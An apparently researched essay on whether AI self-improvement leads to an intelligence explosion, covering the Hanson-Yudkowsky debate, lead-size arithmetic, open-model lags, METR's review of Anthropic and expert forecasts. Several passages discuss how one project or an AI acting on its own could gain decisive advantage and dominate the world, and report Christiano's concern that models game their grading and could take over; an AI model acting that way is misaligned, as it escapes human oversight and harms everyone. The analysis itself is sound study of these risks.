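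In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

If we measure a loop's strength by how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces, a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, and Naam's estimate would put the present one between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, one unit of improvement leads to another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25. AI would be speeding up its own development, but people would still have to produce most of the improvement.

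Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration, but he warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Less than six weeks later, METR reported faster progress inside Anthropic, though that does not necessarily mean runaway acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that automation has not yet produced the gains an explosion would require, but they think the newest systems are probably getting close, while Naam thinks they are a long way off.

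Both judgments rest on data from laboratories where people still do much of the work. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if AI did 50% of the work instantly, and twenty times as fast if it did 95% instantly. A loop that looks ten times too weak when AI does half the work might therefore be strong enough when it does 95%, provided that AI can learn the remaining tasks and there are enough chips to test its ideas.

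## Whether one system would outgrow all the others

If AI research did accelerate dramatically, it might do so in many laboratories at once. If ten companies each made ten years of progress in one year, the world would change enormously, but each company would still have much the same rivals. In the sudden scenario, one system far surpasses everyone else, including all other AI systems. "One system" here means a model and all its copies, together with whoever directs them.

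Speed and concentration are separate claims, although people often combine them. LessWrong Wiki, for example, defines a hard takeoff as an increase in ability that is both fast and local. Computing advanced quickly, with chips improving many millions of times over, but no company or country got far enough ahead in it to dominate the rest.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about concentration began in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Yudkowsky shared with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They debated live in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Both expected machines to surpass people eventually, and Hanson agreed that growth could then be very fast, but for him the issue was "how local will it be?"

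Yudkowsky expected that a system able to rewrite its own design would keep the benefits to itself. One insight into how thinking works would make it better at finding the next, while its rivals would have neither. He believed that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the overall design of a mind, and that good architecture comes mostly from deep insights. He pointed to the many flaws in human reasoning and the large gap between humans and chimpanzees as signs that powerful insights remained undiscovered. In his view, a small group could then make great progress without the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints Hanson's description of this scenario, which begins with one AI and a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale".

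Hanson thought such insights were rare. Research on innovation suggests that most of the value comes from many small improvements by all sorts of builders and users. A leading company makes only a fraction of the improvements it uses and buys or copies the rest, and its rivals buy and copy from it. He also compared earlier leaps in growth. Early humans completely displaced their closest rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread more widely. He thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

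Hanson tested the idea of a runaway small group by imagining a company called UberTool. It keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He said the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, including how to build better computer tools. Nielsen (2015) quotes him as wanting a whole "way of life" rather than "isolated clever tricks". In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing.

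If a small group could pull ahead of everyone else by building tools that improve tools, Engelbart's group had an extraordinary start. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that much would have changed even if Engelbart had visited the future and seen modern software. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate in a large community of users.

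Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. A word processor makes it easier to write down an idea, but the idea still comes from a brain that nobody can redesign. The team also relied mostly on progress made by others. If a group creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own work 50% better adds 0.5% to the total. An AI that could do the research itself would create a far larger share. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue, meaning how much more ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

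This reply explains why Engelbart failed, but it doesn't show that an AI company would succeed. Such a company can write its own software and design its own experiments, but it still depends on other firms for chips and electricity. A lead that came from software alone would therefore be the easiest to keep within the company.

Whether improvements stay in one place also depends on how easily one AI can use what another has learned. In 2008, research groups were building AI systems on incompatible designs. Yudkowsky argued that if two such systems each saw an apple for the first time, they would in effect store the idea in different languages, so it would be easier for each to learn alone than to import the other's knowledge. Hanson answered that young technologies always come in a confusing variety of styles, but that builders then settle on standards, and those who share them usually beat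 those who start from scratch alone.

The two men also disagreed about how fast the AI would have to grow. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week, which he put at roughly sixty doublings of ability, far outside anything in economic history. Yudkowsky said he expected some years of work before the critical point, and that even a two-year rise afterward would support his argument. Hanson replied that the world might then notice after one year and have another year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky thought that keeping the AI secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard-of.

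Hanson expected the first humanlike machines to be emulations, software copies of particular human brains. He conceded that one group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last breakthrough when computers were already far cheaper than human workers, a scenario that combines a jump in ability with a hardware overhang. Yudkowsky conceded in 2011 that a company with emulations only 10% faster than its rivals' probably wouldn't capture the whole market, though "only because the market is inefficient".

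He also warned that people could lose out even if the AI systems all advanced together. Machines might learn to trade improvements, but nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. If Hanson is right, no AI developer would leave the others behind, but everyone else could still lose out to AI.

### What each expected AI to look like

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described the machines that were eventually built, but Hanson was closer on the ingredients of intelligence. In 2011 he wrote that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", with new architecture a minor addition. Today's models learn from huge amounts of human writing in huge data centers. Yudkowsky had expected the critical prototype to run on an ordinary 2-gigahertz processor, and he was emphatically not using neural networks.

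Hanson was wrong about how machines would get the content. He called the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design "pure fantasy". He had more hope for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models come much closer to the method he dismissed, although people filter the data and add a good deal of further training.

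Yudkowsky's prediction about generality has held up better than Hanson's. Yudkowsky doubted that developers could build a machine with humanlike skill at, say, biology research that couldn't also learn many other jobs. Hanson expected specialized software. In 1999 he wrote that software might collectively become much smarter than people long before any single program passed a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still thought the key to intelligence was having many tools that were not fully general. But the leading companies now sell general models that can each write software, prove theorems and find security flaws.

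AI development has fit Hanson's view of sharing better than Yudkowsky's. Most developers settled on broadly similar neural networks and published many of their methods. Models with different designs can also learn from one another through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI systems can exchange much of what they know in ordinary English, rather than the special language Yudkowsky thought they would need.

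Yudkowsky said in 2021 that events had fit his side of the debate better than Hanson's, and that AI had become general faster and earlier than even he had argued. His assessment is fair on speed and generality, but much less convincing on the question they had debated, which was whether one small project would outpace the rest of the world.

### What a lead is worth

The extreme outcome is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces to Bostrom's 2014 book. It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. A project that used this lead to suppress all rivals would become what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker at the top.

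The speed of the takeoff matters because one project usually has a head start on its rivals. A three-month lead lets the first project finish its takeoff before the runner-up begins if a takeoff lasts a week, but hardly matters if it lasts twenty years. However, *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, quotes him as saying that rapid growth after the crossover makes a decisive advantage more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast".

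The simplest case has two projects on the same path, one of them L months behind. If ability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2<sup>L/T</sup>.

If capability doubles every year, a system with a six-month lead is 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.4, times as capable as its follower, which is a comfortable advantage in business. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, times as capable, even though the follower will still reach the leader's present level in six months.

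| Ability doubles every | Six-month lead | Three-month lead | One-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.06 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 8 times | 2 times |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, a project that stays a fixed time ahead of its rival has a growing lead in ability. In Yudkowsky's 1996 example, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, a project six months ahead is 1.25 times as capable as its rival at month 24, twice as capable at month 42 and nine times as capable shortly after month 47.

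These factors compare the leader with one rival, but to dominate the world, a project would have to outdo all its rivals combined. Suppose a hundred projects are equal and one then becomes 64 times as capable as each of the others. If their abilities add up, it has 39% of the total, so the other 99 could still outweigh it by working together. With only four rivals, it would have 94%.

An advantage also takes time to use. Yudkowsky gave the example of self-replicating machines that could build almost anything. A group that had them a week before anyone else might still lose, because nobody would have designed the weapons or other means of control it needed. But a machine that thinks very fast could do a lot of design work during a short lead. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do nearly a year of human thinking in fifty minutes.

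Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that the leader might gain such an advantage even if takeoff is gradual. If AI makes technology advance 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years equals 30 years of ordinary progress. If it makes technology advance 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years does. A country with the weapons of 1940 would have had a very large advantage over one with the weapons of 1910. The leader could protect its position by hoarding its innovations.

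According to Kokotajlo, opponents argue that no project can produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, that trade and theft spread the technology, and that weaker parties form coalitions against the strongest. He accepts that his own argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more along with everything else. By the table's figures, a follower that cuts its delay from six months to one reduces its disadvantage from 64-fold to twofold. The dispute is therefore about whether copying can keep pace with invention, much like the one between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

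Whoever gained a decisive advantage would not have to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world, though it had few of the weapons at first. A project with a much larger lead, or an AI acting on its own, might choose differently.

### The field in late 2026

Several developers are close to the front. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports the scores that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the leading models in October:

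| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |

Kimi comes from a Chinese company that promised to publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model. The others are closed, so customers can use them only through a company's service. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky expected the first working prototype to have a large advantage. He contrasted this with Hanson's view, an existing industry driven by "incremental improvements leaking out of particular organizations". The industry of 2026 looks like the one Hanson expected.

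*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay between closed and open models by finding the first public closed model that had reached each open model's score. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the delay grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months.

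*How far behind is open-source AI?* shows that the delay peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. That favors Hanson, but less than it seems to, because progress has also sped up. When METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, a ten-month delay meant a gap of about 2.7 times in time horizon. Now that it doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month delay means a gap of about 1.8 times. The delay fell by more than two-thirds, but the gap in ability fell by only about a third, if the time horizon is a fair guide to both.

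Public tests may also understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months where the questions were public but 8 to 10 months where they were private.

The leaders' advantage also changes quickly. A Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google taking turns at the top. It reports that Kimi was expected to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the gap was back to 11 or 12 points by December 4, after another round of closed-model releases.

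Companies disagree about how the followers keep up. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models, while Moonshot attributes the gains in its earlier Kimi K3 mainly to its own design work. If the followers keep up mainly through distillation, Hanson is right that knowledge leaks, but the leaders could lengthen their lead by blocking distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after Anthropic had tightened its defenses, which suggests that copying is not the whole explanation.

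Some forces do favor the leaders. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an edge by training directly on feedback from their users, and revenue attracts further investment. Hanson listed this kind of cumulative advantage as one of the conditions that might let one competitor pull far ahead. But it could leave a handful of companies in front rather than just one.

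The strongest support for Yudkowsky's view is that companies have better models than the ones they sell. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the delays he reports only measure the distance to the best public models. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, an open-weight developer three months behind the release is five months behind the company. At the current doubling time, that raises the gap from a factor of 1.8 to 2.6. The company can also use the private model to help develop its successor, so the improvement stays inside the company and leads to further improvement, as Yudkowsky said it would. But its main competitors have private models too, and outsiders can't tell how far apart the companies' private models are.

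## How fast AI research is speeding up and how likely experts think an explosion is

Outsiders learn about these private models mainly from what the companies choose to publish. In 2026 Anthropic released several figures on how much of its research its models do, and in August it gave METR access to unpublished internal data.

### How much of the research AI does

In January 2025, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic approved for its own software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Chan and colleagues also report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

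The second figure is more relevant to the self-improvement loop. If an engineer plans a program, has Claude write it and sends it back six times for corrections, AI has written all the code but has not worked alone. Even 26% would not speed up research much by itself. If AI did that part instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come mostly from AI helping people with the other 74%.

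A straight line through the two figures rises by five percentage points a month and reaches 100% around November 2027. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd got a similar result by extrapolating from Anthropic's data. In his projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Five months is a short record to extend that far, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

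Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic suspects was also somewhat too high.

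Claude has improved most at reaching goals that someone else has set. In one recurring test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

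Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than the staff. The increase is still informative because each model faced the same cases.

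In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's ordinary office work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Its staff worked with the company's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and they interviewed about fifteen people. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

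Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The answer depends a good deal on the method:

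| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analyzing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from other developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

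METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If we take both central figures literally, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The 80% is a guess, and the people closest to the work disagree about the cause. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

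METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life", according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026). METR also found no bottleneck, such as a lack of compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress.

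Readers can't check that last finding, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. The public evidence for a speed-up is therefore much better than the evidence on whether it can continue.

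METR takes no payment for this work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's staff were also not trying to confirm an existing belief, since Mowshowitz reports that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, who had also forecast time horizons, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

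### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI greatly accelerating research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model does not seem close to doing this. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would ordinarily take two. The company must observe or expect this doubling, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

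On November 10, in papers for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on its observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covers only that model, while the later one is about where the research is heading.

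Anthropic had been close to the threshold for months. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, which read the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated that one set of the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

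Expectations are worth counting because test scores for a new model appear only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic admitted in the same papers that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But it has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its statement shows what a company with unusually good data believes, but outsiders have little way to judge whether that belief is sound. The company also has mixed incentives, since a prospectus has to warn investors of risks and rapid progress makes the shares more attractive.

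### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

If AI research doubled in speed and stayed there, ten years of progress would take five. That is a large change, but people could still watch it happen and respond. In an intelligence explosion, the pace keeps rising, so the same progress might take one year or a few months.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Progress then continued at roughly the new rate rather than accelerating further. METR's estimate compares two periods, so it shows only one increase. Evidence of runaway acceleration would require the pace to rise again, and then again after a shorter wait.

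A doubled pace does require AI to be helping researchers a great deal, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. The argument has three steps, and a simplified version goes as follows:

1. Suppose that half of ordinary progress comes from better software and half from more training compute. If compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.
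2. Software progress depends on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally and the compute stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling it takes nine times the labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months at the new pace the researchers need still more help. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is now tenfold.

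The staff reported something similar in informal polls in October, when they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

Redwood Research and Anthropic also disagree about how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers 5 times faster would be enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic had estimated that this would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, or about 40-fold. If Anthropic's staff really are 12 times faster, Redwood's figure implies that the pace should have more than doubled, while Anthropic's implies that it should still be well short of doubling.

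Cotra's third step implies that AI has to give researchers more and more help just to keep progress at twice the old pace. If the models stopped getting better at research, the pace would gradually fall back. If their help grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, the pace keeps rising, much as in the calculations with r above 1. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this second case leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on the assumption that the acceleration compounds, and the most relevant evidence on that question is in the part of METR's work that Anthropic removed.

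### What surveys have asked

In 2016, researchers at AI Impacts and their colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences about the intelligence explosion argument. The argument was that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who answered, 12% thought the argument was quite likely to be broadly correct, 17% thought it was likely, 21% put the chance at about even, 24% thought it was unlikely, and 26% thought it was quite unlikely.

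Respondents to the same survey also estimated what would happen within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at all tasks, and a 20% chance of an explosive improvement in technology worldwide. In 2023, the group put its question about the feedback loop to a much larger sample, and the answers hardly changed. Slightly more than half of respondents said the chance was about even or higher.

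These answers are all conditional on machines taking over research, so a respondent could find the argument quite likely to be correct and still expect that to happen only in 2100. Five years also allows for a takeoff far slower than anything Vinge called hard. The surveys therefore show that many AI researchers took the feedback loop seriously well before the recent acceleration, but they provide little evidence about an overnight explosion.

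For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would develop from an assistant into a developer that works on its own, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show whether this is because of evidence that only company researchers can see, or because people who already expected rapid progress chose to work at the companies.

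In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel when AI will outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with exceptional records of past predictions. The institute published the answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

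Part of the difference between these dates and the forecasts from inside the companies comes from the question the panel was asked. AI could automate AI research and still fail the panel's test because of a single occupation, such as trial law. But people who believe in an explosion would expect AI to pass the test soon after it automated AI research, so a median of 2050 still suggests that the typical panelist doubted an explosion or expected it late. The panel also answered several months before METR's findings on Anthropic.

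### Forecasts and positions in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the best-known detailed forecast, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In this scenario, an AI that programs better than the best people arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The group presented 2027 as plausible, not certain. Its separate takeoff forecast estimated roughly a year between the two events, with wide uncertainty.

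The group has since moved its dates in both directions. By November 2025, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. In December, the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In the new model, the takeoff can last from months to many years, depending heavily on how quickly AI improves at choosing what to research. In April 2026, after better results than the group had expected, Kokotajlo moved his central date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz now puts the measured acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the original scenario. These dates have moved by years within months, so no single one deserves much weight, although the group has been unusually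 open about its changes and its reasons.

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues write that preliminary evidence suggests automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, but they give no probability. The paper's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Based on a tentative extrapolation, AI could complete research projects by mid-2028 that now take months. They also say AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time.

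Clark has personally gone further, putting the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to AInauten's *Behind the Curtain*, a summary of an Axios article. This is a forecast about automation, and the successor might be only slightly better. Anthropic's essay describes several possible futures. In one, which the company considers unlikely, progress stalls because good judgment doesn't come from more compute and data, or because chips and electricity run short. In another, AI does most of the development while people continue to choose the direction and judge the results.

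Paul Christiano, who has argued for a gradual takeoff, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He did not give a probability. According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His warning is compatible with a "slow" takeoff, since a system could take control after two or three years of rapid but visible progress.

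Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold the most skeptical of these positions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that this automation will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organizations than on the technology's abilities.

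That disagreement with Chan and colleagues is over how far the gains will extend beyond well-specified tasks, and how much a laboratory's pace matters to a hospital or a court that changes slowly. It is narrower than a dispute over whether AI research will speed up, and all of them could accept METR's doubling because it concerns well-specified tasks. Chan and colleagues partly concede the second point, acknowledging that experiments, supply chains and regulation could delay the effects of even a superhuman system.

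Nobody in this group forecasts an overnight event. Chan and colleagues' definition, "months or less", leaves room for one, but in their calculation the pace takes about a year and a half to rise tenfold. *AI 2027* and Cotra's extrapolation both allow most of a year. Christiano speaks of three years but does not say how much of that time the takeoff itself would occupy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the effects to depend on institutions, which usually need years or decades to change. Even the shortest of these timelines is dozens of times longer than Vinge's hundred hours.

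### Vinge's dates

In 1993, Vinge expected people to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of hardware. AI enthusiasts had been promising something similar for three decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The earlier limit held, since nothing of the kind existed in 2005. The thirty years ended in 2023, also without a machine that surpassed people in general. The later limit is still about four years away. Kokotajlo's and Clark's forecasts for the automation of coding and research fall before it, while the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fall about twenty years after it.

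Whether Vinge's 2030 date proves right may depend on what counts as superhuman intelligence. Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. Vinge also counted people and networks that become superhuman together with their machines. His dates covered all of these routes, so even if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2030, that would not show that it had come within a hundred hours.
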